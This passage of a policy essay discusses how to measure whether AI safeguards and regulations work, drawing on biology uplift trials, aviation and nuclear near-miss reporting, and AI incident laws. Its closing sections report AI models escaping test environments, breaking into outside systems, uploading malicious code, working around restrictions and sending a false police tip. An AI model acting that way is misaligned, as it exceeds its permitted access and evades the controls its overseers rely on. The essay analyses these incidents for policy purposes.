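Researchers can test part of the experts' estimate. If a safeguard stops a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon, that person is still at least as able to make one as they would be without a chatbot. So the safeguard can lower the success rate of attempts by at most the difference between the rate with an unrestricted chatbot and the rate without one. Researchers call this difference uplift and can measure it on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

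*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

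In the trial, four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of three tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. Their forecasts implied that unrestricted AI would lead to 150 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, all of which a perfect safeguard would prevent.

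This result weakens the case for filters that, in mid-2025, existed mainly to stop beginners from getting help with laboratory work. Those filters may have had little to prevent at the time, while they could still inconvenience biologists with legitimate questions. The result has no bearing on safeguards against cyberattacks, or on help for trained biologists, who can tell good advice from bad. It also can't show how many people would attempt such a project only because they had a chatbot, since the researchers recruited and paid everyone who took part.

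The trial also did not show that AI was useless. So few people finished that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its confidence interval extends to AI users being 2.6 times as likely to succeed. If 6.6% succeed without AI, that could mean about 107 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none.

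### Why the result says little about later models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and later work supports them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique had begun with wrong advice from the models. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. The reanalysis doesn't show how much more, because novices who get good advice may still carry it out badly.

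AI already clearly helps with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews both trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have recently improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk.

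The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The cost is less than 1% of what the Commission expected companies to save each year from dropping the AI literacy duty. The time it took is a greater problem. Developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, so a reviewer who relied on the trial would have been judging safeguards for outdated models. Regulators would need to repeat the trial regularly, ideally with the same team.

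Repeated trials would also improve expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually good predictions, predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They predicted that this chance would be about twice as high if a future trial found fivefold uplift. A government could use such answers to decide in advance which trial results would justify relaxing or tightening a safeguard.

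### Different start dates as a natural experiment

Countries will introduce AI duties at different times, which might allow a difference-in-differences study. The EU's high-risk duties apply to hiring software from December 2027, while Britain so far has no equivalent law. If unfair rejections fell in the EU but stayed the same in Britain, the duties would be a plausible explanation.

This method can miss a rule's effect because companies sell the same software in many countries. Suppose a program unfairly rejects 30 in every 1,000 applicants in both the EU and Britain. To comply with EU law, its maker reduces this to 10, and sells the improved version in Britain too because maintaining two versions is expensive. Unfair rejections fall by 20 per 1,000 in both places, so the method gives an estimated effect of zero. A reviewer would conclude that the duty had done nothing, even though it helped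 applicants in Britain as well as in the EU.

Companies that comply early cause a similar error. If the maker fixes its program in the spring of 2027, the figures from just before the start date already include the benefit, and little seems to change when the duty begins. Other makers may rush unfixed programs onto the market to keep the exemption for existing systems, which would distort the comparison differently. The duties also start on the same day in all 27 EU countries, so a recession or anything else that changes hiring across the EU at that time could look like an effect of the law.

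Differences in enforcement are more promising. National authorities could draw lots to decide which hiring systems to inspect first, as California did with workplaces, and compare the bias in inspected and uninspected systems a year later. They would need a list of every system in the draw, which the Californian researchers lacked. The public register that the Commission tried to abolish could serve as that list for systems that providers consider exempt. The lottery would have to select products rather than employers. Otherwise, employers in both groups could use the same product, and the improved version would again reach both.

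### Which AI harms are frequent enough

Bias in hiring is frequent enough to measure if someone looks for it. If a program selects 10% of applicants from one ethnic group for interview and 8% of equally qualified applicants from another, an auditor would need about 3,200 test applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To find out whether a new duty had halved the gap, the auditor would need about 26,000 from each group before the duty took effect and another 26,000 from each afterwards. Human recruiters could not read that many, but software can score them quickly if its maker gives the auditor access. Sending the applications in matched pairs would reduce the number needed.

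| Harm | How often it happens | What a reviewer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair rejections by hiring or credit software | Possibly every day | Test applications; inspections by lottery |
| Crashes of driverless cars | Often enough for large fleets | Comparison with human drivers over the same distance |
| Serious injuries from AI in machinery | Probably rare for any one product | Records pooled across countries; reconstruction from investigated accidents |
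| An epidemic that someone causes with the help of AI | No known case | Trials of single steps; expert judgement |

For the last of these, even an excellent trial measures only one part of the risk. Someone still has to guess how many people would try and how often success in the laboratory would lead to an outbreak. If each of those guesses is ten times too high, the estimate of prevented deaths is a hundred times too high.

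## Counting near misses, from aviation to AI

A rule against rare disasters can build up a record before any disaster happens if someone counts near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The leaks of hot gas past the space shuttle's seals before the Challenger disaster were near misses. People in aviation and nuclear power have collected reports of such events for about half a century.

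### Reports that pilots can file without punishment

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no channel for warning other airlines.

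The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in April 1976, provides that channel. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that worried them. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the private pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the system.

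NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone. When the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no other violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received over two million reports, including more than 106,000 in 2023, and has never revealed who sent one.

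These reports are useful for discovering how things go wrong, but they don't reliably measure how often that happens. Pilots who fear a fine have an extra reason to file, so stricter enforcement could increase the number of reports even if nobody flew any worse.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores a near miss

A simple count also gives a trivial scare the same weight as an event that nearly killed hundreds of people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this by estimating how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core, the part that holds the fuel.

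An expert committee advised the NRC in 1978 to study such events, which the agency calls precursors. In March 1979, before the agency had acted much on the advice, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and part of the core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but that reactor was running at low power and the operators noticed in time. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency set up the programme in response to the committee's advice and the accident.

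The process starts with reports that plants must file by law, for example when a safety system fails. Reviewers discard about 85% of them as unimportant. For each of the rest, an analyst uses a computer model of that plant, which contains the combinations of failures that could damage the core. The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed and leaves everything else with its usual chance of failing. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant gets 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

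Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two backup generators, which each fail to start one time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that fails one time in 40. The core is damaged only if all three fail:

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 1/100,000, or 10 in a million

If one generator had been out for repair that day, the other two safeguards would have been all that was left:

1/50 × 1/40 = 1/2,000, or 500 in a million

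Real models are more complicated, partly because one cause, such as a flood, can disable several safeguards at once.

Sometimes a safeguard is broken for months but nothing happens that requires it. The NRC then calculates how much the fault increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a plant loses grid power once in 25 years on average and one generator was broken for three months, the chance of a power loss in that time was 1 in 100. If the chance of core damage after a power loss is 500 in a million with the generator broken and 10 in a million with it working, the fault added 1/100 of the difference, or about 5 in a million.

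According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if the risk of core damage it poses is at least one in a million, as an important precursor at 1 in 10,000, and as a significant one at 1 in 1,000. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts looked closely at 24 of them and found nine precursors, and inspectors found one more that no plant had included in these reports.

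### A year of near misses in one number

The NRC report for 2017 lists ten precursors that occurred in that year. Their probabilities are small enough to add together.

| Plant | What happened | Chance of core damage, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 2 | A backup generator was unavailable for 49 days | 80 |
| Waterford | The reactor shut down and lost outside power | 20 |
| LaSalle 2 | A broken valve disabled an emergency cooling system | 20 |
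| Arkansas 1 | Severe weather cut off outside power | 10 |
| Cooper | Three pieces of safety equipment were unavailable at once | 6 |
| Turkey Point 3 | An electrical fault shut the reactor down | 3 |
| Four other events | Faults in pumps and backup generators | 1 to 10 each |
| Total | | 143 to 179 |

Together, the ten events had a chance of roughly 1 in 6,000 of damaging a core somewhere in the country. The United States had 99 reactors at the time, so the average was about 1.6 in a million per reactor. The NRC calculates a yearly index in much the same way, but it also counts a long-lasting fault in every full year that it existed. (The report gives two figures for Turkey Point. Using the higher one would raise the total by about a tenth.)

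A reviewer can use the same models to find out what a safety rule contributed. In the storm example, the plant had a 10 in a million chance of core damage with two working generators, and would have had a 500 in a million chance with only one. If a rule was the reason the plant had a second generator, it reduced the risk that day by 490 in a million. If core damage would cost $10 billion, that reduction was worth $4.9 million. Adding up such figures over a year would measure the rule's benefit even though no reactor had melted.

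That benefit depends on how reliable the model is. Most of the NRC's models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to judge separately. The agency also considers it inappropriate to compare its yearly index with predictions of how often cores will be damaged. The index is better for spotting changes over time, but a few events can dominate it. Hunter finds that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so whether a decade looks good or bad can depend on two events.

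Precursors also show how long a fault can go unnoticed when no accident occurs. Between 2008 and 2017 the NRC found 99 precursors in which equipment was faulty but no event had yet required it to work. In 24 of these cases the fault was at least ten years old, and ten of the faults dated from the plant's construction.

Hunter concludes from the absence of rising trends that the NRC's oversight remains effective. That could be true, but the data would look the same if operators had kept the risk steady for their own reasons. To show that a rule reduced the risk, someone would have to reanalyze the same events without the safeguard it requires.

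### Small accidents and large ones

In 1931 the American insurance engineer H. W. Heinrich wrote that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that fewer small accidents would lead to proportionally fewer disasters.

Small accidents can warn of large ones only if both have the same causes. Handrails and sturdy boots prevent falls but not refinery explosions. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary injuries before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its declining injury rate for a sign that it was adequately controlling the risk of major accidents at its refineries.

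A rise in reported near misses can also be a good sign. NASA's unmanned missions reported more of them when the agency emphasised safety more, presumably because people paid more attention and felt safer speaking up. If a reviewer treats every increase as a failure of the rules, managers will learn to report less. Counting events with instruments avoids much of this problem, since radar records two aircraft passing too close whether or not either pilot reports it.

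### How people judge a lucky escape

People can see a near miss and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a fictional manager who had rushed the launch of an unmanned spacecraft and skipped a check on a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings, in which the mission went well, the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a helpful position, or the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three. Participants rated the manager who got lucky about as highly as the one whose mission went well, and both much higher than the one who lost the spacecraft.

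In a second experiment, participants steering a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on. They knew there was a 95% chance of a severe storm, and a 40% chance that a storm would wreck the wheels. One group also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others, according to a 2011 article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen in *Harvard Business Review*.

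Past escapes can be a good reason to revise an uncertain estimate. At a 40% risk per storm, a rover would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so three survivals would suggest that the true risk was lower. But both groups still put the risk at 40%, and the group that knew about the escapes felt more comfortable with it.

How people describe a near miss can change its effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The effect is not universal. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019; a different Heinrich) found in an experiment that near-losses changed how people traded insurance with each other but not how much they individually thought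 it was worth.

A report of a near miss should include how close the disaster came and what prevented it, because "no one was hurt" is true of every near miss and encourages readers to relax.

### Thousands of close encounters over Washington

The Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington in January 2025 was on an official route that passed under the approach to one of the runways at Reagan National Airport. Even if a helicopter on the route and a plane on the approach both flew exactly as intended, they could be as little as 75 feet apart vertically.

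Several systems had recorded close encounters near the airport for years. The figures come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by Homendy (2026), the head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| What the system recorded | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters, in one voluntary programme | February 2020 to October 2024 | 18 a year |
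| Airliners' automatic instructions to climb or descend to avoid a collision | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 a month |
| Planes and helicopters within 500 feet of each other on two helicopter routes | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Planes and helicopters within about a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

The voluntary reports missed most close encounters. Radar data contain about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on the two helicopter routes alone. Even if every pilot's report had described one of those, the programme would have captured only about a quarter of them.

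Under the widest definition, there were 15,214 encounters in a little over three years, the total Homendy gave reporters in March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. Heinrich's ratio predicts about 50 major accidents alongside that many harmless events. Gizmodo reports that the NTSB considered 85 of the encounters serious, and for those the ratio predicts less than a third of an accident. A reviewer can't use an estimate that varies this much with the definition of a near miss.

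The nuclear method would have been more informative. Suppose an analyst had given each of the 85 serious encounters a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision. Over 39 months, that adds up to:

85 × 0.001 = 0.085 collisions, or about one every 38 years

That would have been alarming for a single airport and a type of accident that could kill everyone on an airliner. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the analyst could have replaced it with a better estimate by simulating how the aircraft might have moved.

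After a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, a local working group also recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. FAA staff were supposed to review such routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that they had reviewed this one. FAA staff also examined near-collisions case by case, which made it harder to see that so many had happened in the same place.

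The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to evaluate the available data among the causes of the accident. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, and luck had made this practice look sound. Homendy notes that because it had worked so often, controllers found it harder to notice when it was going wrong. The controllers' alarm was little help, since researchers estimate that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance.

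The fatal pattern is easier to pick out after a crash. Other airports have helicopters too, and the FAA could not have closed every route with close encounters, but it could have ranked them. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they occur. Outsiders could then see where the agency had not acted, though someone at the FAA would still need a duty to act on the data.

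### Who has to report AI incidents

Lawmakers have begun to require reports on AI, mostly after harm has occurred.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Since when | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | In practice from December 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 | No, but they can trigger an internal review |
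| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | One kind does |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | A new office in the financial regulator | From January 2027 | Much as in California |

Article 73 covers "serious incidents", which the Act defines as malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but 10 if someone has died and 2 for the most disruptive events. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems have been postponed, so it will cover almost nothing until December 2027.

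The incident reports available for the Act's evaluation in 2029 are likely to record injuries from machines better than unfair rejections by hiring programs. Unlawful rejections could count as a serious incident, since they breach applicants' fundamental rights. But the program's maker has to notice the breach before reporting it, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for a serious breach of a model's security, such as theft of the model. It mentions near misses as a reason for a company to review its own risk assessment, but does not require the company to report them.

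California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. Most of California's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This last part is a narrow duty to report near misses, since it applies even when nobody is hurt.

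None of these laws required anyone to publish a count of incidents before December 2026. California's first summary, with the companies' names removed, is due from January 2027, and the state exempts the individual reports from public records requests. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report, as it does pilots. NASA also removes names, but it publishes the reports themselves. A yearly summary may contain too little detail to show which precaution worked.

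In the meantime, reviewers have to rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's incident monitor are both based largely on news reports, so they record what journalists find interesting. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. Hazards are the closest thing in these databases to near misses. The OECD monitor's summaries are partly written by AI, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view.

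### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

The best public record of AI near misses so far comes from Anthropic, which mostly did not have to publish it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet.

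In these tests, the developer switches off a model's usual safeguards against hacking and asks it to attack a simulated computer network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations between April and July.

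The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that brought the total to four cases. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library that programmers download from. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

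Some of these events were more than near misses, because breaking into a company's systems is a harm even if nothing worse follows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a clearer near miss, in which models exploited various mistakes in how staff had set up test environments but didn't compromise anything outside them.

On a plain reading, probably none of the events met California's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was injured, and Anthropic found in its investigation of the hacking cases that Claude never tried to hide what it had done. If Anthropic had kept quiet, SB 53 would probably not have revealed these cases.

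### What a reviewer could learn from them

The disclosures are strong evidence that AI models can take harmful actions on real systems. A reviewer can no longer call this hazard purely theoretical, as NetChoice could say of catastrophic harm in 2024. But the disclosures do not show how likely a catastrophe is.

They also do not provide a usable rate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, but four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the larger search covered far more material. The first is closer to what a reviewer needs, because it includes only runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. But those runs were not independent, since one partner's mistake was behind all the known cases. Fixing that mistake could bring the rate close to zero, and a new mistake elsewhere could quickly raise it again.

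The number of known cases grew between July and October, but so did the effort to find them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The increase therefore doesn't show whether the models were getting worse. Future figures will be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations, so such incidents should become rarer there even if the models behave exactly as before.

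The reports are most useful for judging specific precautions. In the hacking cases, the isolation of the test environment failed, which supports a duty to check isolation before a test begins. The police tip was discovered only after about two months, which supports a duty to monitor models while they work. Anthropic has since built a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. If a law required such a system, each blocked attempt would be evidence of what the duty achieved, much like the discriminatory voting changes that the US Justice Department blocked under preclearance. The reports provide no evidence about the EU's duties for hiring software, because none of the events involved an unfair rejection.

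Researchers can replay AI near misses, which they can't do with those in aviation. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, then ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A regulator could use such replays to estimate the kind of probability the NRC calculates. If a model attacked in 200 out of 1,000 replays, the estimated chance of an attack would be about 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. If a required safeguard reduced this to 1%, the 19-point drop would directly measure the safeguard's effect in that situation.

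A replay cannot show how much damage a real attack would have caused, and a model that detects a replay may behave differently. Someone would also have to keep the complete record of each incident, which a reporting duty could require. Outsiders would need access to the model, perhaps after its developer had withdrawn it.

### Whether publishing protects a rule

Publishing near misses can lead to action. According to Axios, Anthropic paused some training and moved teams to security work until they had met set criteria. But Anthropic made these changes itself, and no legislature had strengthened a rule or rejected a proposal to weaken one because of the reports. The Washington collision shows that an agency can hold years of near-miss data and still leave a dangerous route open.

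Publishing can also hurt the company that does it. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The complaint was fair, but a company that had never searched its records would have avoided this criticism. If companies expect more thorough searches to bring worse publicity, they have a reason to search less. The public may also react to the number of incidents rather than how close any came to serious harm. A long list of trivial incidents could make people ignore the next report, as nuisance alerts make air traffic controllers ignore later alerts.

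These problems could be reduced by borrowing from the nuclear and aviation systems. All nuclear plants must report the same kinds of event, so a plant does not single itself out by being honest, and the NRC publishes how serious each event was. Pilots report to a body that cannot punish them, and they lose their protection only for deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. An AI law could combine the two by requiring every large developer to search its records in the same way and report near misses to a body that cannot fine it. That body would publish each case without the company's name, identify the safeguard that prevented serious harm, and estimate how close the harm came to happening.

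Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and a description of the model might identify the company. Limited immunity would then matter more than anonymity. Lawmakers would have to decide which events the immunity should cover. It would be hard to justify protecting a developer whose model had broken into another company's systems, but if only harmless events qualified, developers would have a reason to describe every event as harmless.
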